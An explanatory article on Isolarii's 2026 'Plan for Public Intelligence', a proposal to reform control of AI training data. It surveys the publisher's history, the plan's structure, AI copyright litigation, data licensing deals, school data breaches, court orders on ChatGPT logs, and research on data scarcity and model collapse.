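# The Plan for Public Intelligence, Isolarii's proposal to reform American tech

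## What is the Plan for Public Intelligence, and who wrote it?

*The Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), from the small New York literary press Isolarii, proposes to change who controls the data that artificial intelligence depends on. Isolarii's founder, Sebastian Clark, wants to take control of data away from the companies that now gather it and make the data more useful to the public. The memo, P4PI for short, combines five ideas that usually belong to different fields. The institutions that store data would no longer be the ones that compute on it. People and organisations would trade permission for one agreed use of their information, instead of handing over the information itself as they do today. Public universities would anchor the system, which would use openly published chip designs and cooperative infrastructure.

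The web page is dated November 2026 and subtitled "A democratic reformation of American tech". Clark signed the author's note on 31 August, about two months before the US midterm elections. He is the only signatory, though he writes as "we" throughout. He asks "under what conditions can intelligence become common infrastructure?" He calls that infrastructure "public intelligence", meaning data, knowledge and computation that a society runs in common, roughly as it runs roads or libraries. He uses "intelligence" to mean the sharing of knowledge in general, not just AI.

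### A press that makes very small books

Clark and the actor India Ennenga started Isolarii in 2020, during lockdown. In an April 2022 profile of the pair for *Air Mail*, Clavarino described a subscription business that posted members a candy-coloured, pocket-size book every two months. The idea goes back to 2014, when Clark went to China to research labour rights and ended up working in an iPhone factory in Dongguan. Ennenga, who then worked at *The Paris Review*, sent him a small copy of René Daumal's allegorical novel *Mount Analogue*, which he told Clavarino was "really the anti-iPhone".

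The resemblance to a phone is deliberate. Ennenga explained in ArtReview's *Isolarii Books Fight Against the Endless Scroll* that the books copy an iPhone's text size and number of words per line, so one typical volume has 80 to 100 words on a page. "We're not Luddites," she said, "but we're resistant to the automation of thought." The press takes its name from the *isolarii*, or "island books", of Renaissance Venice, which mixed maps of distant islands with facts, poetry and hearsay.

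Isolarii's early books give no sign of an interest in computing. The first was a study of farmed salmon and the dye that colours it, followed by an anthology of Russian feminist poetry and three stories by the Chinese novelist Can Xue. Its best-known work on current events was a war diary by the Ukrainian writer and photographer Yevgenia Belorusets. She wrote from Kyiv every day from 24 February to 5 April 2022, with one to five photographs a day, while *Der Spiegel* published the German text and Isolarii the English (Belorusets, 2022, *A Wartime Diary*).

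In the company's first months, after the third book, Anderson interviewed both founders for the magazine *032c* in *Books by ISOLARII*. Clark said that networked databases now govern everything, so that "all a book can really be is an island". He also raised the complaint that people have lost "the ability [...] to lead the lives they want to lead". He uses almost the same words in his 2026 author's note, where he calls this loss of belief the common root of the crises in AI and in education. At the time of the interview he wanted to equip people with better narratives, but in the plan he wants new institutions and new mathematics instead.

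Ennenga told Anderson that the press took its idea of an archipelago from the Caribbean philosopher Édouard Glissant, who saw that islands can share a history while each keeps its autonomy. Someone drawn to that idea could easily take an interest in techniques that let parties work with each other's information without surrendering it. Glissant probably also influenced the title of the plan's conclusion, "Opacity, sovereignty and personhood", since opacity was his word for a person's right not to be fully legible to others.

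### From ISBN 2.0 to Ethereum

Clark's account of how he got to cryptography begins with "ISBN 2.0", which he describes as "a way to own one's likeness in the twenty-first century". The comparison is loose, because an ordinary ISBN identifies one edition of a book to shops and libraries but confers no ownership. Clark may mean, though this is a guess, that a face, a voice or a body of writing needs an identifier through which others can find the owner and ask for terms, now that software can imitate all of them. The author's note describes the idea only in that phrase and doesn't explain how it would work, and a search on 6 December 2026 found no other mention of it.

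Clark writes that pursuing it took him through the ageing legal arrangements of Hollywood studios, into research labs around Ethereum, and into the design of data structures for university libraries. He also says he has had an unusually close view of the agreements AI labs have sought with institutions that hold data. That would be valuable evidence, since the parties tend to keep such contracts confidential. But he names no studio, library or agreement in the note, so readers have to take this part on trust.

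The Ethereum connection is much easier to check. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that can also run programs. Its co-founder Vitalik Buterin published a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Isolarii then published the essay as a book, number 13 in its catalogue. The bookshop After 8 Books' page for the edition, *My Techno-Optimism*, gives 2025 as the year of publication and mentions links to a directory of related techniques and protocols. magCulture's *Isolarii #13* names Clark and Luca Mantero as the book's editors.

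Buterin calls his position "d/acc". The "acc" is for accelerationism, the view that technology should advance faster, and the "d" can stand for defensive, democratic, decentralised or directional. He particularly wants to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power around. The sales text on Perimeter Books' *Vitalik Buterin* page shows why this might appeal to a literary press. It says cryptography becomes "our de facto skin", protecting a person's likeness, intellect, savings and words. Clark also uses the word "likeness" for ISBN 2.0. The same text ranks zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else) alongside *The Rights of Man* as a possible force for freedom. The text is promotional, and it is not evidence that the methods work at the scale a public system would need.

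Clark also thanks Buterin's "friends around the Ethereum Foundation and 0xPARC". 0xPARC is a research group whose co-founders work on programmable cryptography, the field on which Clark bases the technical half of his plan. The field's methods let general programs run on hidden data or prove facts about it. Devcon (2024), the programme of an Ethereum conference, lists two of those co-founders and Buterin as speakers on 15 November 2024, in a series of talks on what programmable cryptography could do for digital infrastructure "beyond blockchain".

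Most of the others Clark thanks come from art and the humanities. They include the historian Jo Guldi, the media theorist Wendy Chun, the artists Philippe Parreno and Adrián Villar Rojas, and the research group Forensic Architecture, which investigates state violence. The curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, Belorusets, Glissant and Buterin are all Isolarii authors. Clark also credits the late anthropologist David Graeber and the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He claims little originality for the plan's parts and says that whatever it contributes lies in how it combines other people's ideas about property, networks, education and civic action. None of the people he thanks has signed the memo, and the acknowledgements don't show that they endorse it.

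### How the memo is laid out

Isolarii numbers the memo's paragraphs. A long diagnosis comes first, then the five components of the proposal.

| Part | Paragraphs | Entry in the contents list |
|---|---|---|
| The enclosure of data | 1–52 | I (a) Appropriation, I (b) Liability |
| A separation of powers for computation | 53–61 | II |
| Markets in computational rights and data | 62–84 | none |
| The public university | 86–117 | III |
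| Open silicon | after 117 | IV |
| Cooperative infrastructure and affordability | after 117 | V |
| Opacity, sovereignty and personhood | after 117 | Conclusion |

This account draws on the author's note, the contents list and the introduction, which summarises the diagnosis and the components up to and including the university. For open silicon and cooperative infrastructure, it draws only on their headings.

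Clark compares tech companies' gathering of data to Enclosure, the fencing of common land in England into private property. He argues that data has also become a liability to those who hold it, which has already paralysed civic institutions and will soon paralyse AI models. The plan's first component is a rule that those who hold data should not be the ones who compute on it. The second is a market in "computational warrants", permissions to use information for one agreed purpose. The third would rebuild the public university around the new system and set up protected places for data there, which Clark calls data sanctuaries. He chooses the university partly because it already connects to schools, libraries and research hospitals, and partly because he wants a public counterpart to what Silicon Valley built at Stanford, which he describes as a very productive combination of federal research,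 intellectual property, finance and recruitment.

The paragraph numbers give a rough idea of where the effort went. Of the first 117 paragraphs, 52 cover the diagnosis and 32 cover the university. The attention to the university fits the author's note, where Clark describes his focus as "a reinvention of the public university". The separation of powers gets nine paragraphs, although Clark calls it the kernel of an end to surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from the close tracking of people's behaviour. It is the most technically demanding part, and the shortest of those with a known length.

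The introduction lists markets as the second of five components, but the contents list omits them, going straight from the separation of powers to the university. The links in that list skip from "s3" to "s5" at the same point, so markets probably had their own section at some stage of drafting. It is unclear whether Clark merged that section into a neighbouring one or forgot to list it. The warrants are still important to the plan, because he writes that the new arrangement "requires a market infrastructure" built on them.

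### The case in the introduction

Clark tells the history of Silicon Valley as a series of swings, from hardware to networks, then to software and internet platforms, and now back to hardware with the huge computing clusters behind AI. He argues that the aim throughout was to get better at collecting and using data. He concludes that data has become a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital. Yet no civil mechanism governs how anyone acquires it, and there is no general market in which to exchange it. Instead, brokers arrange bulk licences and training deals. He calls these brokers the "bucket shops" of this century, after the offices where Americans of the late 1800s bet on share prices without any shares changing hands.

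He then dismisses most of the proposed remedies, including boycotts, sabotage of data centres and moratoria on building them. He also rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's demand for the redistribution of corporate equity and an offer of equity from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In his view, making the public shareholders would pay people a little for the expropriation of their own minds.

By the time the memo appeared, voters had warmed to some of these remedies. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) reviewed the November midterms. The governor-elect of Texas and a senator-elect from South Carolina had both run on a data centre moratorium, a senator-elect from Michigan had promised a public "AI dividend", and ballot measures to curb data centres had passed overwhelmingly. Clark therefore published his plan when voters were sympathetic to its complaint but had already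 backed other remedies.

The plan has had no visible effect on that debate so far. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no reviews of it or published responses to it, including from the people it credits. The plan was at most about a month old then, and the press that usually covers Isolarii writes about books and art.

### Training, inference and what the plan leaves alone

Clark says AI models depend on the information they can "harvest for training and later access at inference". Data enters an AI system at these two points.

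A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer's computers feed it passages of text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The computers then score it on the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that fragment, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7, and 1% gives about 4.6. The computers adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and they repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. When training ends, the developer freezes the numbers.

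Inference means running the finished model. A user types a request, and the system may add documents, search results or database records. The model uses all of this to calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text. The system picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's parameters usually don't change during inference.

The difference between training and inference matters for any scheme of permissions. Suppose a hospital lets a company train a model on its patient records. The information the model picks up is spread through billions of numbers, and there is no simple way to take one patient back out, so permission to train is closer to a sale. If a finished model only reads one record to answer one question, the hospital can withdraw its permission by refusing the next request.

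Isolarii says the plan would govern only "the inputs and the terms", not the models or what they produce. This avoids disputes over speech and over which models a company may release. But a company that had bought every permission it needed could still train a model that deceives its users or breaks into computers, and the plan's rules on data would not stop it. Clark touches on such dangers when he calls data an "attack surface" for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Locking data away may well protect it from such a system, but that is not the same as controlling the system. Abdul El Sayed, the Michigan senator-elect and one of the winners in Marwick's survey, had called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models themselves. Clark proposes no such power, so any influence his plan gave the public over AI companies would have to come from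 the data they need.

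## Who controls data now, and what does holding it cost?

Before proposing anything, Clark complains that technology companies have appropriated data and that holding it has become a liability. These complaints seem slightly at odds, since companies rarely take things that cost them money to keep. Both can be true if the gains and costs fall on different parties or arrive at different times, so it helps to trace who has paid whom, and for what.

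### What enclosure took, and what copying takes

In much of medieval England, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared rights to common land, where they could graze a cow or gather firewood. Enclosure ended those shared rights and gave each piece of ground a single owner, who could hedge it and keep everyone else out. Landlords at first enclosed land by private agreement or by force, but from the eighteenth century they mostly went through Parliament. The main landowners of a parish petitioned for an act, and commissioners then surveyed the fields and allotted new plots. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England. People with legal title received land in exchange for their old rights, but those who had used the common only by custom often received nothing.

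Isolarii's introduction describes the accumulation of data as "a land grab whose only historical equivalent is Enclosure". The comparison works only if copying people's data deprives them of something other than the data. Villagers shut out of the common could no longer graze cows there, but a novelist whose book a company has copied still has the book and can go on selling it.

Copying can deprive people of income when the copier builds a product that customers buy instead of the original. It also weakens their bargaining power, because a company that already has a copy has little reason to negotiate for one. They also lose control over how their work is used. For example, someone who answered strangers' plumbing questions on a forum in 2015 never agreed to help train a commercial chatbot.

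Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit had around 73 million daily users at the time, so the deal brought in roughly 80 cents a year per daily user, and it paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit has since sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for gathering posts without a licence.

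That second step most resembles Enclosure, because one owner starts deciding who may use the collection and at what price. Copying a public post doesn't restrict access to it, since anyone else can still read the original.

The law professor James Boyle borrowed the word "enclosure" before Clark did. In 2003 he wrote of a "second enclosure movement", the spread of copyright and patents over material that had been free to all. Clark wants people to have more say over their information, which requires some right to exclude others from it, so he risks adding to the stronger property rights that Boyle warned about.

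Clark complains that there is "no civil mechanism to govern data's acquisition", but parliamentary enclosure had one, with petitions, surveyors and compensation. It was legal and orderly, and it still left many villagers with nothing, because the commissioners recognised some claims and ignored others. A mechanism for data could easily leave people with nothing for the same reason.

### The price of a pirated book

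The claim that no civil mechanism exists is wrong for books. After Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, the novelist Andrea Bartz and other authors sued. The case depended on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model was fair use, but building a general-purpose library out of pirated books was not (Contreras, 2026). Companies could therefore train on books they had bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then settled before trial.

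Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The lawyers may take up to a quarter of the fund plus expenses, and the rest goes to the books' copyright owners, usually the author and publisher. By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 had validly opted out.

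The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. An author owns the copyright in a book even if no one registers it, so this rule excluded people with valid claims. Some objected, and the judge overruled them. The enclosure commissioners made a similar distinction between formal title and other claims.

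The $3,000 is also unrelated to what a book adds to a model. The court compared it with $750, the usual minimum award for infringement under US law, and noted that it was four times as high. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one second-hand copy of a novel and scans it for training owes the author nothing.

The settlement also doesn't set terms for the future. Authors gave up claims over past copying but kept any claims over what Claude writes, and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed, so even the settlement of past claims may not be final.

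### A year of rulings that point different ways

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge reached the same result for almost the opposite reasons. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that training on books without permission would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because the authors' lawyers had not presented the evidence to prove it. Each judge based his decision on the evidence in front of him, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, so neither case settles the matter for anyone else.

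On 29 September 2026, an appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the AI company lost. The case concerned Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Three University of Toronto students founded a rival, ROSS Intelligence, to answer legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, ROSS trained its system on some 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on headnotes, and the "great" answers were mostly the passages that Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes.

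The court held that ROSS had unfairly copied 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, fewer than one in ten thousand of the 28 million reported in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, only passages from public opinions. The court looked beyond the training step to the finished product, which helped lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw does. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but used headnotes because it was quicker, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

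ROSS's system generated no text, and the court said explicitly that this wasn't a case about generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to try to apply its reasoning to chatbots almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. That doctrine denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, which is a real concern with one-sentence statements of legal rules.

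*Ross* ought to make Clark uneasy about relying on copyright. His complaint that Google "built a private architecture over public information" also fits Westlaw. The court opinions are public, but Thomson Reuters owns the layer that makes them easy to search. Copyright protected that layer against a start-up that had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. A right to refuse copying helps whoever owns material that others want to copy, which is often a large company.

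The biggest decision is still to come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or so combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied without a licence and now sell products that compete with the originals. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI has quoted 20 supportive briefs, including one from the US government.

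Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users' requests are what cause Claude to print lyrics, according to the summary of its filing in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). At a hearing in late October, the judge called its fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Days later, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

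Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted over 100 lawsuits against AI companies by June, most of them about copyright, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month. Such lawsuits are a civil mechanism of a sort, but a slow and expensive one. Copyright also protects only creative expression, not facts such as a blood pressure reading, a record of someone's movements or a list of their purchases.

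### Licences, opt-outs and crawlers

Clark is closer to the truth when he says that data has no general market. There are many deals, but the parties negotiate each one separately and seldom publish the price. The figures below come from press reports at the time.

| Buyer and seller | Year | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Reddit | 2024 | About $60 million a year | Access to users' posts |
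| OpenAI, News Corp | 2024 | Over $250 million across five years, partly in credits | Current and archived journalism |
| Microsoft, HarperCollins | 2024 | $5,000 a book, half of it for the author | Training on selected non-fiction for three years |
| Amazon, *New York Times* | 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Articles and recipes, for training and for display |

HarperCollins asked each author for consent, and its $5,000 for three years is more than Anthropic paid per book to settle the piracy claims. But no going rate is published for books or for anything else in the table. The sellers are large organisations with archives valuable enough to justify hiring a lawyer, while a local historian with a website has no one to contact about selling.

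Money doesn't always go to the owner of the material. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let OpenAI use its characters in the Sora video generator and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*. Warner Music settled its suits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and agreed to launch joint platforms with them. Deals like these mix a licence, a settlement and a business partnership, so it is hard to say what anyone paid for the data.

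Rights holders still insist that a market exists, because their court cases depend on it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, told Judge Stein that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist, and cited deals for newspapers, photographs and recorded music. If companies normally pay for training data, then copying without payment deprives the owner of a fee, which counts against fair use. The argument is partly circular, because companies buy licences in part for fear that courts will require them, and courts then consider whether companies buy licences. A clear win for OpenAI could lower many of these prices, although publishers could still charge for new articles behind a paywall.

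The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. For online material, the owner must make that reservation in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, and to publish a summary of their training material.

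An opt-out requires the owner to act. If the owner says nothing, mining is allowed, and the directive sets no fee for it. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner opts out. German courts have disagreed over whether an opt-out written in a website's terms of use counts as machine-readable. An owner who opts out today can't retrieve copies that a developer lawfully made last year.

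Engineers have tried to automate requests for permission to use data. Since 1994 websites have posted a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may visit, but compliance is voluntary. In July 2025 the network company Cloudflare began testing a system that can enforce a price. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns the code 402, "payment required", and the amount. The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or leave without the page. Two months later a group that included Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing, a standard format for stating terms. A site can offer its pages free with attribution, charge each time a crawler collects one, or charge each time a model uses one in an answer.

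That last option is close to what Clark wants, a price for one specific use. But a site can attach terms only to its own pages, not to copies that others have already made or reposted, and payment per answer works only if the AI company counts honestly. The person described on a page has no say, because whoever runs the site sets the terms.

Clark is therefore wrong about published work, which has several mechanisms, though all are patchy. He is largely right about personal information in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. Some states let residents refuse the sale of their data, and since January 2026 Californians have been able to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. These laws help people leave a data trade that others run, but give them no way to offer their information for one purpose and refuse it for another.

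### When stored records become a liability

Clark's second complaint is that "the compounding liability of holding data" has paralysed civic institutions and will soon paralyse AI models too. The costs are real. IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach in the United States at $10.2 million, counting the investigation, notices to victims, lost business and legal bills. The 2024 attack on the payments processor Change Healthcare cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year.

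Two federal laws add duties for the institutions Clark most wants to involve. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. These organisations may use records to treat patients, collect payment and run their operations. For most other uses, they must either get the patient's written authorisation or remove identifying details. One approved method is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names and phone numbers. After a breach, they must notify patients within 60 days, and if it affects 500 or more people they must also tell the government promptly. HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information, so it usually doesn't apply when a patient describes symptoms to a consumer chatbot.

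The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires schools and universities that take federal education money to get written consent from a parent, or from an adult student, before disclosing records that identify a student. The exceptions are broad. For example, a school may treat a contractor as a "school official" if the contractor does work staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over the records. Software companies get student files largely through this exception. The ultimate penalty, loss of federal funds, is so drastic that schools have rarely had to fear it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue under the act.

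There is some good evidence that rules and fears of this kind stop useful work. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that HIPAA's privacy rule impeded important health research while protecting privacy less well than it should. In education, the clearest case is inBloom, a non-profit that started with about $100 million in philanthropic money to store and connect student records for several states. Parents objected, states withdrew, and inBloom closed in 2014. Its closure closely fits the paralysis Clark describes, though public distrust contributed more to it than legal liability did.

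### The PowerSchool breach

Ten years later most American school districts kept their records in commercial software anyway. PowerSchool sells one of the most widely used systems. In December 2024 a 19-year-old student, Matthew Lane, broke into it with a stolen password. The records he took included Social Security numbers, medical conditions and disciplinary histories, according to NationGraph's *A 20-Year-Old Stole 62 Million Kids' Records*.

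Nobody has settled how many people the breach affected. The headline figure of 62 million students matches a claim in the attackers' extortion demand, which *Powerschool data breach us canada schools cyberattack* reports as 62,488,628 students and 9,506,624 teachers. Attackers have good reason to exaggerate. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) puts the total at nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 districts.

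PowerSchool paid a ransom of $2.85 million, or about six cents for each of those 50 million people. The payment didn't stop another criminal from later using the same data to extort individual school districts, as the student newspaper M-A Chronicle (2026) reported. Stolen data is non-rival too, so a thief who promises to delete it can keep a copy.

Students, teachers and school districts are suing PowerSchool, its owner Bain Capital and a contractor, Movate, over a security breach, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation* (2026), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. In March 2026 a judge let negligence claims against Movate go forward, along with claims by one group of districts.

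A separate PowerSchool case concerns Naviance, the company's college-planning service, and not the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). PowerSchool and Chicago's public schools agreed in 2026 to pay $17.25 million over allegations that they had secretly tracked and recorded students' communications, Government Technology reported. Up to 10 million families might share the money. If all of them do, each would get about $1.73 before legal fees.

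Settlements elsewhere have been even smaller. Illuminate Education, another software supplier, paid three states $5.1 million after a 2021 breach, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws*. The breach exposed the data of more than 10 million students, according to K-12 Dive, so the payment comes to about 50 cents a student.

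Schools kept collecting records and passing them to suppliers, so the liability in these figures doesn't seem to paralyse anyone. If anything, holding children's data has cost too little, because the payments are tiny beside the harm a stolen Social Security number can do over a lifetime. The breach does support a narrower version of Clark's argument. A small district can't run secure systems on its own, so it hands its records to a specialist. Thousands of districts choose the same specialist, and one password then opens all their records. The risk of holding data pushes it towards fewer and larger holders, which also gives those holders more control. Districts remain at risk after outsourcing, and some have faced extortion.

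### The ChatGPT logs

In May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all its ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The *New York Times* and other publishers wanted to search these logs for evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises. Judge Stein upheld it in June, noting that the company's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025) describes. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

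A dispute over whether OpenAI had to produce chat logs took longer to resolve. It concerned a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She found that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" protected users well enough, Law360 reported. She refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

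Wang also noted that OpenAI stores "tens of billions" of logs, so the 20 million-log sample was at most a thousandth of the total, as Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

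Removing names from conversations doesn't always hide who wrote them. In 2006 AOL posted about 20 million search queries on the open web with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia. The ChatGPT logs are much safer because the court restricts who may see them. Still, millions of people had their conversations copied for a lawsuit they had no part in.

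Clark can fairly use this case to show that storing data carries a risk the holder doesn't fully control. Some business customers had arranged for OpenAI not to retain their requests, so the order to preserve logs didn't affect them. But not keeping data also has a drawback that the plan would have to address, because publishers can use the logs to check whether ChatGPT copied their work. If nobody could read any conversation, users would have more privacy, but OpenAI would be harder to hold to account.

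The case offers little support for the prediction of paralysis, though. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while the preservation order was in force. Storing extra logs and litigating cost the company money, but neither stopped it from training models or serving users.

The liability that could stop a model comes from the appropriation of copyrighted work, Clark's first complaint. If OpenAI lost on fair use and paid the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 for all 10.8 million works in the New York litigation, it would owe about $32 billion, or about $8 billion at the statutory minimum of $750 per work. The true figure could be far lower, since some works may not qualify and a court may count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work. The *Times* also asked in its 2023 complaint for the destruction of models trained on its articles. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept its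 models.

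## Do AI models depend on human data as much as the plan assumes?

Clark's plan controls only the data that goes into AI models, so it gives the public power over AI companies only if those companies can't get the same results with data they already have or can make. In Isolarii's introduction, Clark assumes they can't. He calls language models "sophisticated mechanisms for recompiling and repurposing data", with "no ghost, just a shell" inside. He also calls data "irreducibly real", arguing that attempts to synthesise it fail.

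Research on synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or program produces, has made the second claim outdated. The first is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as recompiling.

### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the stock of public human text good enough to train on is about 300 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times, and its 90% range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about ten times as many as it used for the first Llama a year earlier.

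They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on business decisions. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large model trained on less, so a company with many users may choose to train a smaller model on more text, which would use up the stock sooner.

An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved back after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that a model can be trained on the same text several times without much harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends on how developers filter and reuse it, as well as on how much people write. Villalobos and colleagues also noted that AI companies spent far more on computing than on data. They expected this to reverse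 if data became the bottleneck, and Clark's plan depends on a similar reversal.

### Training on a model's own output

The best-known evidence for Clark's view is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It describes "model collapse", which happens when each model trains on text from the one before it. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output has almost no variety. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on a thousand sentences generated by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training data would then give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it.

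The researchers took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so a lower score is better. The first model scored 34 on the real articles. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

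But when they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using a collection of simple children's stories and models of 9 million to 125 million parameters. The models got steadily worse when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or improved when the output was added to a growing set that still included the original stories. The larger amount of data didn't explain the difference, because an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly.

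They also proved a version of this for linear regression, the fitting of straight lines to data. If the first model's error is *E* and each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds another *E*, so the error after *n* generations is *nE*. If the data accumulates instead, the newest output makes up only 1/*n* of the training data, and because the error is squared, it adds at most *E*/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays below about 1.64*E*, however many generations follow.

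GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "real" data in the story experiment. That counts against the idea that only human writing can keep a model from degrading, although those two models were trained on human writing. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and it apparently stopped drawing glasses.

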